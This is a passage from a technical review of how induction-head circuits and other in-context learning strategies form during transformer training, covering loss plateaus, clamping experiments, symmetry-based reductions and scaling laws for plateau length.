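$$z = \frac{e^{y}-1}{e^{y}+2N}\,w, \qquad z' = \frac{e^{y}}{e^{y}+2N}\,w$$

$$y = \text{beta}\cdot\frac{e^{\text{delta}}}{e^{\text{delta}}+N}$$

Here $y$ is the layer-2 score of the correct label, $z$ is its lead over the other labels in the context, and $z'$ is its lead over labels outside the context.

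If all three strengths start at zero, the loss is $\ln 32 = 3.47$. Changing delta or beta has no effect, because their effects are multiplied by w, so only w has a nonzero gradient. As w grows, the model rules out the labels missing from the context, and the loss falls towards $\ln 8 = 2.08$. The growth in w gives beta a nonzero gradient, and the growth in beta then gives delta one. Each strength then speeds up the growth of the others, and the loss drops sharply, which Reddy calls a cliff.

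If there are only eight labels and every context contains all of them, picking a label from the context is no better than guessing, so this account predicts that w has no slope at the start either. In Reddy's test of this case, only two of six runs reached the in-context solution, while the other four slowly settled on a worse one. The full network was also unreliable in this setting.

Whether a partial solution helps the model learn the finished circuit depends on what it trains. Picking a label from the context helps because it trains the readout, which the finished circuit also uses. But counting single symbols makes layer 1 attend more to the current token, which later training has to reverse.

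### Holding parts of the circuit fixed

Singh and colleagues use a toy example to show how parts that need each other can produce a plateau. In its simplest form, three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ have to learn to have a product of 1, and the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2$. The gradient for $a$ contains the factor $bc$, so $a$ learns slowly while the other two are small. If all three start at 0.1 and follow the gradient continuously, they develop as follows:

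| Time | Each number | Product | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.499 |
| 5.0 | 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.492 |
| 6.7 | 0.3 | 0.027 | 0.473 |
| 8.5 | 0.6 | 0.216 | 0.307 |
| 9.5 | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.037 |

By time 5.0 each number has doubled, but the loss has fallen by only 1.4%. If $b$ and $c$ are 1 from the start, there is no plateau, and the loss reaches 0.037 at time 1.2.

They applied the same idea to the transformer with a method they call clamping, which holds part of the computation at its ideal result throughout training and lets the rest learn around it. Clamping can show which parts delayed learning, whereas removing a part after training shows only what the finished model needs. In these experiments, they followed a single layer-2 head.

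| Held at its ideal from the start | Still to learn | What the loss did |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Long plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| All of layer 1 | Matching and copying | Sharper drop, about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | Layer 1 and matching | Short plateau, then a drop of about 50,000 iterations |
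| Layer 1 and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth decline |
| Layer 1 and matching | Copying | Smooth decline from the start |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three subcircuits together cause the delay: one in layer 1 that finds and copies the previous token, one in layer 2 that does the matching, and one that copies the label to the output. These correspond closely to delta, beta and w. Earlier explanations focused on the first two and treated label copying as easy. Clamping also showed that the data can slow the learning of these subcircuits separately. More image classes slowed the learning of matching but not label copying, while more labels slowed label copying but not matching.

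The drop may be shorter with layer 1 clamped partly because Singh and colleagues also kept the layer's output separate from the original tokens, which makes the remaining task a little easier. A plateau still remained, so matching and copying delay each other even when layer 1 is clamped.

### Several heads doing the same job

The full models in this study had eight heads in each layer, and all eight layer-2 heads came to behave at least somewhat like induction heads. Removing the strongest one lowered accuracy by only about 1 percentage point, and removing any of the others had almost no effect. A researcher who only removed heads one at a time might conclude that none of them mattered.

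With the other seven heads removed, the strongest head reached about 98%. The seven weaker heads together also reached about 98%, and one of them reached 75% alone. The heads add their outputs, so several imperfect heads can replace a good one.

A single layer-2 head is enough to learn the task. Singh and colleagues trained models with only one of the eight layer-2 heads working, and each model learned the task, but later than the full model did. Extra heads therefore seem to speed up learning. The head that learned fastest alone was also the first to emerge in the full model, but the other heads did not emerge in order of how fast they learned alone.

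Layer 1 also had redundant heads. Three of them attended to the previous token, and they fed the induction heads in overlapping combinations. Removing the other five layer-1 heads while holding layer 2's attention fixed lowered accuracy to 34%, so those five must have changed the content that layer 2 copied. This is called value composition, and the textbook circuit lacks it.

### How sudden is the change?

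In the toy example, the numbers grow throughout the plateau while the loss barely moves. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, found the same in a trained transformer. The model had to add neighbouring numbers in a list and give the remainder after division by 17, which a one-layer model can do. The share of attention that went to the right positions rose from near 0 to about 0.8 over the whole of training, and part of that rise came between steps 50 and 150, when the loss was hardly falling.

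They also showed that this hidden progress affects when the model learns. Multiplying the attention at the right positions by 10 from the start made the model learn sooner, and multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 made it learn much later. Starting with the fully trained attention pattern removed the plateau, but starting with the fully trained feed-forward block or embeddings did not. Their main model used attention without a softmax, so the softmax can't be the only cause of such plateaus.

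Learning looks less gradual on induction tasks. In Reddy's networks, attention to the previous token stayed flat until the jump. But attention weights are a poor measure of early progress. At position 100, raising delta from 0 to 3 increases the previous token's share of attention from 0.01 to 0.17, and raising it from 3 to 6 increases the share to 0.80. So even if delta grew at a constant rate, the attention weight would barely change at first and then rise quickly. Muşat and colleagues avoided this problem by plotting the strengths delta, beta and w directly, and found that their growth drives the drop in loss.

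Even a direct measure of one part can jump because of changes in other parts. Singh and colleagues took snapshots from ordinary training, gave each one perfect matching, and measured how well it copied. Copying appeared abruptly across these snapshots. When matching was perfect throughout training, however, copying improved smoothly from the beginning. Copying can therefore be learned gradually, but in ordinary training the other parts have to develop first.

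"Sudden" therefore describes the model's behaviour and its finished attention patterns fairly well, but not the learning that leads up to them. The jump also doesn't require unusual data at the moment it happens. In language models, *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that the training samples that contribute most to induction heads are spread evenly over training, even though the heads' scores rise abruptly.

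### The same jump with random vectors

Language has repeated words, uneven frequencies and pairs that often occur together, and any of these could affect when the circuit forms. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal, 2026) removes all three by using new random vectors as the tokens in each sequence. The query is a noisy version of one earlier vector, at a random position, and the model must output the vector right after that one, transformed by a fixed matrix. No two sequences share tokens, so there are no pairs to memorise, and the model can identify the matching vector only by comparing it with the query.

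The loss still plateaus and then drops. In a two-layer transformer with contexts of eight vectors, no head looked like a previous-token head or an induction head at step 120 of training. By step 200 the loss had dropped, the layer-1 heads attended to the previous token, and the layer-2 heads attended to the vector after the match. Models with up to 32 layers behaved similarly, but one-layer models never solved the task. The drop came later and was more gradual when matches were noisier or contexts were long relative to the size of the vectors, so its steepness depends on the task.

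The circuit also worked on other data. Gonon and colleagues froze the trained attention layers and retrained only the input and output layers on the handwritten characters that Singh and colleagues had used. The model reached 90% accuracy with at most a third of the computation needed to train from scratch. Recurrent models and the similar state-space models did much worse on the benchmark than transformers of the same size, even with 30 times as many training steps.

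Even without the language-like structure, a model that cannot find the match can still give a partial answer by outputting the average of the seven candidate vectors. This lowers the error by one seventh compared with always answering zero. Like counting single symbols, this strategy uses the context without looking for a match.

Gonon and colleagues also analysed a simplified model that only has to learn the matching. They proved that if training succeeds and certain technical conditions hold, the matching weights keep growing, ever more slowly, in the direction that best separates the true match from the other vectors. Attention therefore increasingly concentrates on the right position. But they fixed the previous-token head and the copying in advance, which removes the interaction between parts that produced the long plateau in the clamping experiments. They leave the sharp drop in full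 transformers as an open question.

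## What sets how long the circuit takes to form?

A longer context lengthens the plateau before the circuit forms, but theories differ on how much. In one theory, going from 256 to 1,024 item-label pairs makes the plateau about 16 times as long. In another, the same increase in the length of a Markov-chain sequence makes it about 3 times as long. Each theory matches the small models it describes, so the difference must come from the tasks and the training.

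Time here means the number of training steps multiplied by the step size. As the context gets longer, computing time grows faster than this, because each step also requires more computation.

### From thousands of weights to three

Muşat and colleagues study the item-label task in a simplified two-layer model. Each attention layer appends its output to the residual stream instead of adding it, so the contents never overlap, and a single matrix replaces the product of the query and key matrices. Items, labels and position vectors are random and new in every sequence. A label has the same position vector as its item, but with the two halves swapped, so layer 1 can learn one fixed rule for finding a label's item.

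Symmetry is what keeps this model's weights within 19 directions. Suppose we rotate all the item and label vectors in the same way. Since these vectors point in random directions, the rotated sequences are exactly as likely as the original ones, so the average gradient must stay the same. But rotating the data also rotates the gradient. If $G$ is the part of the gradient that compares one item with another, then for every rotation or reflection $E$,

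$$G = E\,G\,E^\top$$

If $E$ flips the sign of one coordinate, each entry of $G$ that links this coordinate to another must equal its own negative, so it is zero. Swapping pairs of coordinates shows that the diagonal entries are all equal. $G$ is therefore a single number times the identity matrix, whatever the vectors' dimension.

The position vectors allow fewer rotations because a rotation must preserve the relation between the two halves. This leaves two numbers, one for comparing position vectors directly and one for comparing them after the swap. The gradient is zero for comparisons between an item or label and a position, so one full comparison takes three numbers.

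Layer 1 makes one such comparison, which takes 3 numbers. By layer 2, each position holds both its original vectors and those that layer 1 copied. Either kind can serve as the query and either as the key, which makes four comparisons and 12 numbers. The readout adds four numbers, one for each route by which an item or label can reach the end of the model. The total is $3 + 12 + 4 = 19$. Weights that start at zero fit this pattern, and so does the gradient added at each training step, so the weights keep fitting it throughout training.

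The induction circuit uses one number from each group. Delta is the swapped-position number in layer 1, beta compares the query's own content with the content layer 1 copied, and w reads out what layer 2 copied.

### The readout comes first and the previous-token head last

To calculate how long the circuit takes to form, Muşat and colleagues let only these three strengths change. They start all three at zero, measure the loss as squared error and treat training as continuous. All vectors are orthogonal and have length one, and the query always refers to the last pair. The model can't exploit this by learning to attend to a fixed position, because the position vectors are random.

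The paper defines a strength as having emerged when it first exceeds 1/2. It proves that w always emerges first, then beta, then delta. The time w takes to emerge is proportional to $N$, the number of pairs, while the times for beta and delta are proportional to $N^2$. Reddy's three-number model had the same order but did not include a law for the times.

The rates behind the theorem are simple when the context is long and attention is still almost uniform:

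$$\frac{d\,\text{w}}{dt} \approx \frac{1-\text{w}}{N}, \qquad \frac{d\,\text{beta}}{dt} \approx \frac{\text{w}\,e^{\text{delta}}}{2N^2}, \qquad \frac{d\,\text{delta}}{dt} \approx \text{beta}\cdot\frac{d\,\text{beta}}{dt}$$

Untrained attention returns the average of all $2N$ items and labels in the context. The correct label makes up $1/(2N)$ of this average, so outputting the average is slightly better than outputting zero, and w starts to grow at a rate of $1/N$.

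Once the readout works, attending to the correct label lowers the loss. This can train beta before layer 1 has learned anything. An untrained layer 1 gives each label an average of everything before it, including the label's own item. Because of the causal mask, the last item appears in its own label's average but not in any earlier one. The match is weak, since this item makes up only about $1/(2N)$ of the average. The layer-2 head also gives the correct label only $1/(2N)$ of its attention, so a small change in the label's score moves very little attention. Multiplying these two factors gives the $N^2$.

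Delta sharpens the signal that beta uses, so it has no effect while beta is zero. Delta grows at beta times the rate at which beta grows, so it is about $\text{beta}^2/2$ while these approximations hold. When beta reaches 1, delta is about 1/2 and $e^{\text{delta}}$ has begun to speed up beta's growth, which in turn speeds up delta's.

With 32 pairs, these equations predict that w emerges at about time 22, beta at about 1,000 and delta at about 1,800. The readout alone lowers the loss only from 1 to $1 - 1/(2N)$, or 0.984, and the loss stays close to that value until the strengths begin to grow rapidly. When Muşat and colleagues simulated the training for different numbers of pairs, the times approached the predicted quadratic growth.

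### A plateau with a slight slope

Gibson and colleagues derive a different law for the Markov-chain task. They consider the limit of unlimited training chains, where memorising tables is useless, and use a similar symmetry argument to reduce the number of parameters in the transformer. Since no symbol is special, swapping two symbols throughout the data changes nothing on average. In a matrix that compares symbols, the diagonal entries must therefore all be equal, and the off-diagonal entries must equal one another. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the softmax output, so each matrix can be described by one number, the difference between its two values.

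The result is the symmetry-constrained attention-only transformer, or SA-transformer. It has one such number in layer 1 and four in layer 2, along with learned relative biases for the distance between positions. Its prediction is a weighted mixture of four simpler ones:

- the current symbol, repeated
- the average of the symbols that layer 1 attends to
- the average of the symbols that layer 2 attends to
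- the average of what layer 1 has copied to the positions that layer 2 attends to

The four weights must sum to one, so only three are independent, which brings the number of scalars to eight. The statistical induction head uses the third prediction, whose weight corresponds to w.

To test the symmetry argument, Gibson and colleagues left the matrices unconstrained in training. The diagonal entries still grew equally. Apart from the mixture weights, only beta and delta grew noticeably. Beta is the number used to compare the current symbol with those copied by layer 1, and delta is the layer-1 bias for a distance of one.

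At the start of training, both layers attend evenly to the whole sequence. Repeating the current symbol is usually a bad guess, so the first weight quickly falls to zero. The other three predictions all give the symbol frequencies, and each has a weight of 1/3. The model is now on the plateau that Edelman and colleagues observed.

If we replace the counts in each sequence by their long-run averages, the loss at this point has no slope in either beta or delta, because neither half of the circuit helps without the other. The lowest-order term that changes the loss is the product of beta and delta. This makes the point a saddle, where the loss falls if beta and delta both increase or both become negative. A model exactly on the saddle would stay there because the gradient is zero, yet training reliably led to the circuit.

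Two small biases that don't show up in the long-run averages both favor forming the circuit. The bias on delta exists because the next symbol is slightly more likely than usual to match the one before the current symbol. This happens because some symbols tend to repeat, as in a run of three identical symbols. Attending to the previous symbol therefore slightly improves the second prediction in the mixture. That improvement gives delta its first push, although the finished circuit doesn't use the second prediction.

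The bias on beta comes from the imperfect averages in layer 1. Suppose the current symbol is "a", and "b" often follows "a" in this chain. At a position $i$ that holds "b", the layer-1 average covers $i$ symbols, and the one just before the "b" is more likely than usual to be "a". The average therefore contains slightly too much "a". Raising beta shifts attention towards such positions, which makes "b" more likely, as it should be. This is the same effect that sets beta moving in the item-label model. Position $i$ contributes about $1/i$, and the contributions add up to the harmonic number $H_L = 1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/L$, which is roughly $\ln L + 0.58$. For a sequence of $L$ symbols, the initial rates are

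$$\frac{d\,\text{beta}}{dt} \approx \frac{I\,H_L}{3L}, \qquad \frac{d\,\text{delta}}{dt} \approx \frac{F_1}{3L}$$

Here $F_1$ measures the tendency to return, and $I$ measures how much the next symbol depends on the current one. With ten symbols and all transition tables equally likely, $F_1$ is $9/110$, or about 0.08. If the symbols are about equally common, $I$ is also close to 0.08. Beta then initially grows about $H_L$ times as fast as delta, or about 7.5 times as fast at $L = 1{,}024$.

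Beta also contributes to delta's growth, as in the item-label model. According to the equations, this contribution exceeds the direct one once beta is above about $1/\ln L$, or 0.14 at this length. The loss drops steeply when both strengths are near 1.

### Removing one of the biases

Gibson and colleagues tested this account by randomly redrawing the second-to-last symbol of each generated sequence. This breaks the link between that symbol and the one the model has to predict, but leaves the longer-range statistics intact. Delta should then no longer grow directly, only through beta. Since beta grows in proportion to time $t$, delta should grow as $t^2$ instead of $t$.

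As predicted, the SA-transformer's beta grew linearly with both kinds of data, while its delta grew linearly with the original data and quadratically with the altered data. The quadratic growth again reflects the relation $\text{delta} \approx \text{beta}^2/2$. In the item-label model, nothing drives delta directly, so the relation holds from the start.

Beta grows fastest, so it determines when the loss drops. If the model learns only from the last prediction in each sequence, the time until the drop grows as $L/\ln L$. Language models usually learn from every prediction, including those made after only a few symbols, where beta's slope is much steeper. Averaging the slope over all context lengths up to $L$ gives a time that grows as $2L/(\ln L)^2$.

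Gibson and colleagues confirmed the first law in the SA-transformer and in a less restricted model with learned embeddings, queries, keys and values. The laws hold for stochastic gradient descent with relative biases, but not for other combinations that use the AdamW optimiser or rotary encoding. This is a serious restriction because the transformer in which the same study traced its circuits uses both AdamW and rotary encoding.

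Both failures are understandable. AdamW divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so the steps need not shrink as $1/L$ even when the gradient does. With rotary encoding, the model has to adjust many angles and lengths together instead of a single bias.

### Why one law is quadratic and the other is not

In both theories, beta starts from the weak signal in an untrained layer 1. How fast it grows depends on how many positions match the query, where they are, and how much the loss falls when a little more attention goes to them. A short calculation for the first moments of training, with the readout in place and constants left out, gives these rates:

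| Matches in the context | Squared error | Log loss on the copied probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| One, always at the end | $1/L^2$ | $1/L$ |
| One, anywhere | $\ln L / L^2$ | $\ln L / L$ |
| A fixed share of all positions | $\ln L / L$ | $\ln L / L$ |

The item-label model of Muşat and colleagues is in the top left corner and the SA-transformer is in the bottom right. The position of the match accounts only for the logarithm. A match near the start is averaged with few other tokens in layer 1, so its signal is stronger than that of a match at the end.

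The remaining factor of $L$ has two possible sources, and either is enough. In a Markov chain with a fixed number of symbols, the current symbol has occurred many times before, and every occurrence adds to the slope. With a single match, the factor can come from using log loss instead of squared error. Doubling the correct label's share from 1/2,000 to 1/1,000 hardly changes the squared error, but it lowers the log loss by $\ln 2$, as any doubling would. The two effects don't combine, because when there are many matches the correct symbol already has a sizeable probability.

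The right-hand column assumes that the copied amounts are the predicted probabilities, as in the SA-transformer. A standard transformer uses them as logits. If w is moderate, the standard transformer's log loss responds to a small shift of attention much as squared error does, and the number of matches matters again.

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* proves that if the relevant pair occurs $b$ times in a context that is long compared with $b$, the gradient for the induction circuit is $b$ times as large as with a single occurrence. Muşat and colleagues had suggested that repeating an item within a sequence might speed up learning by making the context effectively shorter. By this theorem, repetition helps even when the context length stays the same.

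### Small starting weights lengthen the wait

Neither theory includes the size of the starting weights, because both assume the weights start at zero. This works only because they treat the product of the query and key matrices as a single matrix. If a model learns the two matrices separately and both start at zero, neither matrix has a gradient, because each one's effect is multiplied by the other.

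Wang and colleagues keep them separate. Their model has to produce two outputs, the third-last token of the sequence and the result of an induction head. They train layer 1 until it attends only to the previous token and then train layer 2. The matching strength is the product of a query number and a key number, both of which start at a small value $\sigma$. Each number grows at a rate proportional to the other, so both grow exponentially, and the length of the plateau is proportional to

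$$L \,\ln\frac{1}{\sigma}$$

Reducing $\sigma$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles the length of the plateau, and quadrupling the context length makes the plateau four times as long. The plateau also lengthens when the induction head contributes less to the target, because the first output then dominates the loss. This law leaves out the interaction between delta and beta, since layer 1 is already complete when timing begins.

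### How much data the copying step needs

In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) study the amount of training data instead of training time. They ask which attention pattern is most probable in a model trained on $P$ sequences. Their task covers only the first half of the circuit. A single attention layer sees random tokens and must output the previous token at each position, except the first, where it must output the last token in the sequence. The training data contain the right answers, so the layer can learn the copying step without a matching head or a readout forming first.

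The theory is Bayesian. It starts with a prior under which small weights are more likely than large ones, updates it with the training data, and sums over all weights that produce the same attention pattern to get a probability for each pattern. Symmetry again makes the problem small enough to solve, because every relevant pattern is a mixture of uniform attention and attention to the previous token. With softmax, the attention weights sum to one, so a single number describes the mixture.

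The prior penalises the square of the attention scores, while the data favour copying. To give one of $L$ tokens a substantial share of the attention, a softmax head must raise that token's score by an amount proportional to $\ln L$, so the penalty grows as $(\ln L)^2$. The benefit from the data grows as $P/L$, so the two balance when $P$ is proportional to $L(\ln L)^2$.

Patterns in between are less probable, because a moderate lead in the score already carries a penalty but moves little attention. The probability therefore has two peaks, one near uniform attention and one near copying. As $P$ increases, the second peak overtakes the first and the most probable pattern jumps, which physicists call a first-order phase transition. In Lavie and colleagues' main experiment, the jump happened at about 300 training sequences.

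Linear attention, which uses the scores without a softmax, contributes nothing to the output when trained on very little data. By about 100 sequences, it attends evenly to the whole context, as softmax attention does from the start. This change is continuous but has a definite starting point, and the data it needs grows as $V^2$ for a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. Attention then gradually shifts to the previous token, which requires an amount of data that grows as $L^{3/2}V^{1/2}$. For long sequences, softmax attention therefore needs less data to learn to copy, but it learns more abruptly.

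Lavie and colleagues compared these predictions with networks trained by Adam, a widely used optimiser, and with networks sampled by a noisy version of gradient descent that approximates the Bayesian probabilities. Both sets of networks closely matched the predictions. With softmax attention, every run reached the predicted pattern. Some runs with linear attention got stuck in a worse solution, and the researchers left those runs out of the comparison.

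Lavie and colleagues conclude from the jump that copying appears without an advance signal and so cannot be predicted from measurements of the model. Their conclusion concerns a series of trained models, each given more data than the last, so a single training run may still give warning. In the two theories of training time, beta and delta grow throughout the plateau, and anyone with access to the weights could track them.

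Lavie and colleagues also point out that a law for how long a stage lasts cannot show whether the change at its end is a true jump or a fast, smooth change. The Bayesian theory can be used to distinguish the two, but only for one layer without a causal mask. In the item-label model, beta gets its first signal from the mask, so the result may not carry over to the full circuit. Their derivation also assumes very wide models and strong regularisation.

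Increasing the context from 256 to 1,024, measured in pairs for the item-label model and in tokens for the others, has the following effect under each law:

| Model | What the law describes | Growth | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item-label model, one match at the end | Training time | $N^2$ | 16 |
| Layers trained one after the other | Training time | $L$ | 4 |
| SA-transformer, last prediction only | Training time | $L/\ln L$ | 3.2 |
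| SA-transformer setting, every prediction | Training time | $2L/(\ln L)^2$ | 2.6 |
| Copying step, softmax attention | Training sequences | $L(\ln L)^2$ | 6.3 |
| Copying step, linear attention | Training sequences | $L^{3/2}$ | 8 |

The last two factors can't be compared with the others, because a model can train on the same sequences many times. For language models, researchers have fitted a law to measurements instead of deriving one.

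### One theorem for many tasks

The 19 directions belong to one task and one architecture. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* extends the idea to attention-only transformers with any number of layers and heads, and to any task in which the model predicts the next token from a list of short blocks. These tasks include the item-label task, where each block is a pair, as well as chains of look-ups and copying after several matching tokens.

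The theorem describes a small set of elementary actions. When blocks have two tokens, a head can look for the same token, a partner that the model has memorised, the same position or the previous position. It can apply each action to the original vectors or to anything that earlier heads have copied. If a model's weights are a combination of these actions, the average gradient is too, so training keeps the weights within the set of such combinations, which is called an invariant manifold.

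The proof works like the one for 19 directions but uses different symmetries. It swaps tokens in ways that preserve memorised partnerships and shifts the positions of whole blocks, rather than rotating vectors. Neither change affects a sequence's probability or the attention scores of a model already on the manifold, so the average gradient must have the same symmetry.

A model with two layers of one head each has 28 directions, regardless of vocabulary or embedding size. Four of these are the layer 1 actions. Layer 2 has 16, because its query and its key can each use either original or copied vectors. The readout has eight, because four kinds of content can reach it and it can output either the token itself or its partner. Leaving out memorised partners reduces the three groups to 3, 12 and 4, for the earlier total of 19. Counted the same way, a three-layer model has 100 directions.

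The theorem assumes that embeddings are orthogonal, that the query and key matrices are combined into one, and that the matrices determining what a head copies stay fixed. Like its predecessor, it applies to the gradient averaged over all possible data. It proves only that a model on the manifold stays there. Randomly initialized weights are not on the manifold, and the proof does not show that training brings them closer to it.

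In the experiments, a randomly initialised two-layer model moved closer to the manifold during training, and its learning was concentrated in four of the 28 directions. Three were delta, beta and w, and the fourth stored memorised partners. When the experimenters moved the model back onto these four directions after every step, it learned much as the unrestricted model did.

### When several circuits are possible

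In a two-layer model with one head per layer, the induction circuit can form in only one place. A third layer allows three versions, because the previous-token head and the induction head can be in layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. All three solve the same task, so the data do not favour any one of them.

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* varied two starting values in such a model and recorded which circuit formed. One was how strongly layer 2 matches what layer 1 copied, and the other was how strongly layer 3 matches what layer 2 copied. These values determined which circuit formed, and for some starting values a tiny change was enough to switch from one circuit to another.

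A circuit's own starting strength only partly determines whether it wins. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 tends to form when its own matching strength starts high. The circuit in layers 1 and 3 benefits from a high matching strength in layer 2, which it doesn't use. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 needs high starting values for both its own matching strength and that of the circuit in layers 2 and 3.

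The paper attributes this to the parts the circuits share. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 and the one in layers 1 and 3 both need a previous-token head in layer 1, so progress on one helps the other, and the boundary between them is gradual. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 needs the same layers for different jobs and competes with both, which makes its boundaries sharp. A strong start for this circuit can hold back the one in layers 1 and 3, which makes it easier for the one in layers 1 and 2 to form. Training in 12 runs appears to fit this explanation, but the experiment varied only two of the many starting values, and there is still no general rule for predicting which circuit will win.

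## What other ways of learning from context do small transformers develop?

The induction circuit copies what followed an earlier match. Copying doesn't help when the query is new, and it doesn't use what the model has learned about the sequences it usually sees. Small transformers can also learn to recognise which familiar process produced the context, or to fit a numerical rule to the examples in it. An attention-only model trained on repeated tokens is unlikely to show either ability, because recognition depends on feed-forward blocks and rule-fitting can be seen only when the query differs from every example.

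### Four strategies for the same sequence

Gibson and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with feed-forward blocks on sequences of up to 256 symbols, each drawn from one of $K$ recurring ten-symbol Markov chains. A model can generalise by counting within the sequence, or memorise by recognising the chain and recalling its transition table. Either approach can use the frequencies of single symbols or of neighbouring pairs.

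Suppose that a model knows two chains with symbols "a" and "b". In one, each symbol is followed by the other symbol with probability 0.8, and in the other with probability 0.2. For the earlier sequence "a b a b b a b a a b a", the four strategies give these predictions:

| Strategy | How it predicts | Probability that "b" comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Generalise from single symbols | "b" makes up 5 of 11 symbols | 0.45 |
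| Generalise from pairs | "b" followed "a" 4 times out of 5, with the usual correction | 0.71 |
| Memorise, using single symbols | Both chains produce equal numbers of "a" and "b", so it averages their tables | 0.50 |
| Memorise, using pairs | The symbol changed 8 times out of 10, which makes the first chain 4,096 times as likely | 0.80 |

The chains in the experiment also differed in their symbol frequencies, so a chain could be identified from single symbols, but only slowly. With 128 chains, an ideal memorising strategy nears its best performance after about 100 symbols if it uses pairs and after about 1,000 if it uses single symbols. Counting pairs takes about 10,000 symbols to match the better of these two, because it has to estimate the whole table from the sequence.

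Gibson and colleagues compared the trained models with these four ideal strategies for values of $K$ from 8 to 1,024. The models' predictions almost always came close to one of the four.

### A circuit for each strategy

To find the circuits, Gibson and colleagues treated the transformer as a graph with 23 connections between its parts. They neutralised one connection at a time, as in their analysis of the statistical induction head, and kept those whose loss changed the predictions most. They then neutralised all the others together and tested whether adding or removing a connection made a difference. This gave one circuit for each strategy:

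| Strategy | Layer 1 attention | Layer 2 attention | Feed-forward blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalise from single symbols | Even over the sequence | Not needed | The first turns the frequencies into a prediction |
| Memorise, using single symbols | Even over the sequence | Minor role | Both combine the frequencies with the current symbol to recall a table |
| Generalise from pairs | Previous symbol | Positions after earlier copies of the current symbol | They pass on and convert what attention finds |
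| Memorise, using pairs | Previous symbol | Spread over the sequence | The first encodes each pair, and the second recalls a table |

Both strategies that use pairs need a previous-token head, so finding such a head does not show that a model has an induction circuit. The two differ in layer 2, which either searches for matches or averages over everything. A one-layer version of the model learned only the strategies that use single symbols.

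### Recognising a known chain

Gibson and colleagues call the circuit that memorises with pairs a task recognition head, though it involves both attention layers and both feed-forward blocks. It works in three stages:

1. **Encoding.** Layer 1 attention brings the previous symbol to each position, and the first feed-forward block turns the pair into a vector $\lambda$.
2. **Pooling.** Layer 2 attention averages these vectors over the sequence. The result is the task vector $\varphi$, which indicates which chain the sequence came from.
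3. **Decoding.** The second feed-forward block combines the task vector with the current symbol and produces the prediction.

In symbols, with $\psi$ for the decoder,

$$\varphi = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{i=2}^{L}\lambda(t_{i-1},t_i), \qquad P = \psi(t_L,\varphi)$$

The encoding has to be nonlinear. If layer 1 attends only to the previous token, attention alone can only give each position a sum, $f(t_{i-1}) + g(t_i)$. The average of these sums is the average of $f$ plus the average of $g$, so it depends only on how often each symbol occurs. For example, the sequences "a b a b a b a b" and "a a a a b b b b" each contain seven adjacent pairs. In both sequences, the first members of the pairs are four "a"s and three "b"s, and the second members are three "a"s and four "b"s. Every linear encoding therefore has the same average for both sequences.

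A feed-forward block can instead compute whether the two symbols in a pair differ. This feature averages 1 in the alternating sequence and 1/7 in the other, so it distinguishes them. No sum $f + g$ can express this feature, because the sum would have to be 0 for "aa" and "bb" but 1 for "ab" and "ba". Adding the values for "aa" and "bb" gives the same four terms as adding those for "ab" and "ba", so the totals would have to be equal. An attention-only model with this pattern of attention therefore cannot build the task vector, however large it is.

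To test whether the vector determines the prediction, Gibson and colleagues ran a model on a sequence from chain A but replaced the output of layer 2 attention with the output from a sequence from chain B. The model then applied B's table to the current symbol in A's sequence. In the two-chain example, this would change the probability of "b" after "a" from 0.8 to 0.2, even though every symbol in the context still came from the first chain. A similar replacement worked in the circuit that memorises with single symbols, where the task vector comes from layer 1.

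The vector seems to identify the chain rather than store its pair frequencies. At least when there were not too many chains, a linear decoder found more information about the chain's identity in the vector than one would expect if it stored only pair frequencies. The decoder did not find more information about pair frequencies than one would expect if the vector stored only the chain's identity. This fits the idea that the tables themselves are in the decoder's weights.

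The traced circuit is incomplete for models trained on 64 or 128 chains. It performed poorly by itself, and restoring performance required many more connections. Replacing the task vector still changed these models' predictions as expected, which is good evidence for the vector's role even though the rest of the circuit is unclear.

### Generalising with a task vector

The same three-stage circuit can also generalise to new chains. Gibson and colleagues showed this with a reduced model that receives neighbouring pairs directly and always averages their encodings evenly, so it cannot form an induction head. When trained on enough different chains, the model came close to ideal pair counting on new ones if the task vector had at least about $m^2$ dimensions for $m$ symbols.

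This number follows from how the vector is built. A task vector is the sum of the encodings of all $m^2$ possible pairs, each weighted by the pair's frequency. If the vector has far fewer dimensions, different sets of frequencies must produce the same vector, so the decoder cannot recover the table. A shorter vector can still be enough to distinguish a limited number of known chains.

With ten symbols, the vector needs about 100 dimensions, but the main transformer's residual stream had only 64. Once the experimenters widened the stream to about 100, the transformer showed all four strategies even with its second layer forced to attend evenly. A model's success on new chains therefore does not prove that it has an induction head. A long vector does not guarantee generalisation, since the reduced model still memorised when there were few training chains.

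### Fitting a rule with one gradient step

Copying and recognition both fail on in-context linear regression. Each context contains $N$ inputs $x_i$ and their outputs $y_i = w \cdot x_i$, with a new hidden vector $w$ for every context. The model must give the output for a query $x_q$, which usually matches none of the examples.

A standard way to fit such a rule is gradient descent on the squared error. Starting from $w = 0$, one step with learning rate $\eta$ gives the estimate and prediction

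$$\hat{w} = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,x_i, \qquad \hat{y} = \hat{w}\cdot x_q = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_q)$$

The last expression has the form of an attention layer. The dot product $x_i \cdot x_q$ is a score between the query and an example, and $y_i$ is the content to copy. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, used this to write out weights for a single attention head that performs the step exactly. Their head uses linear attention, without a softmax. Each position holds an input and its output together, and the query has a 0 in place of its output. With a starting estimate of zero, the weights are

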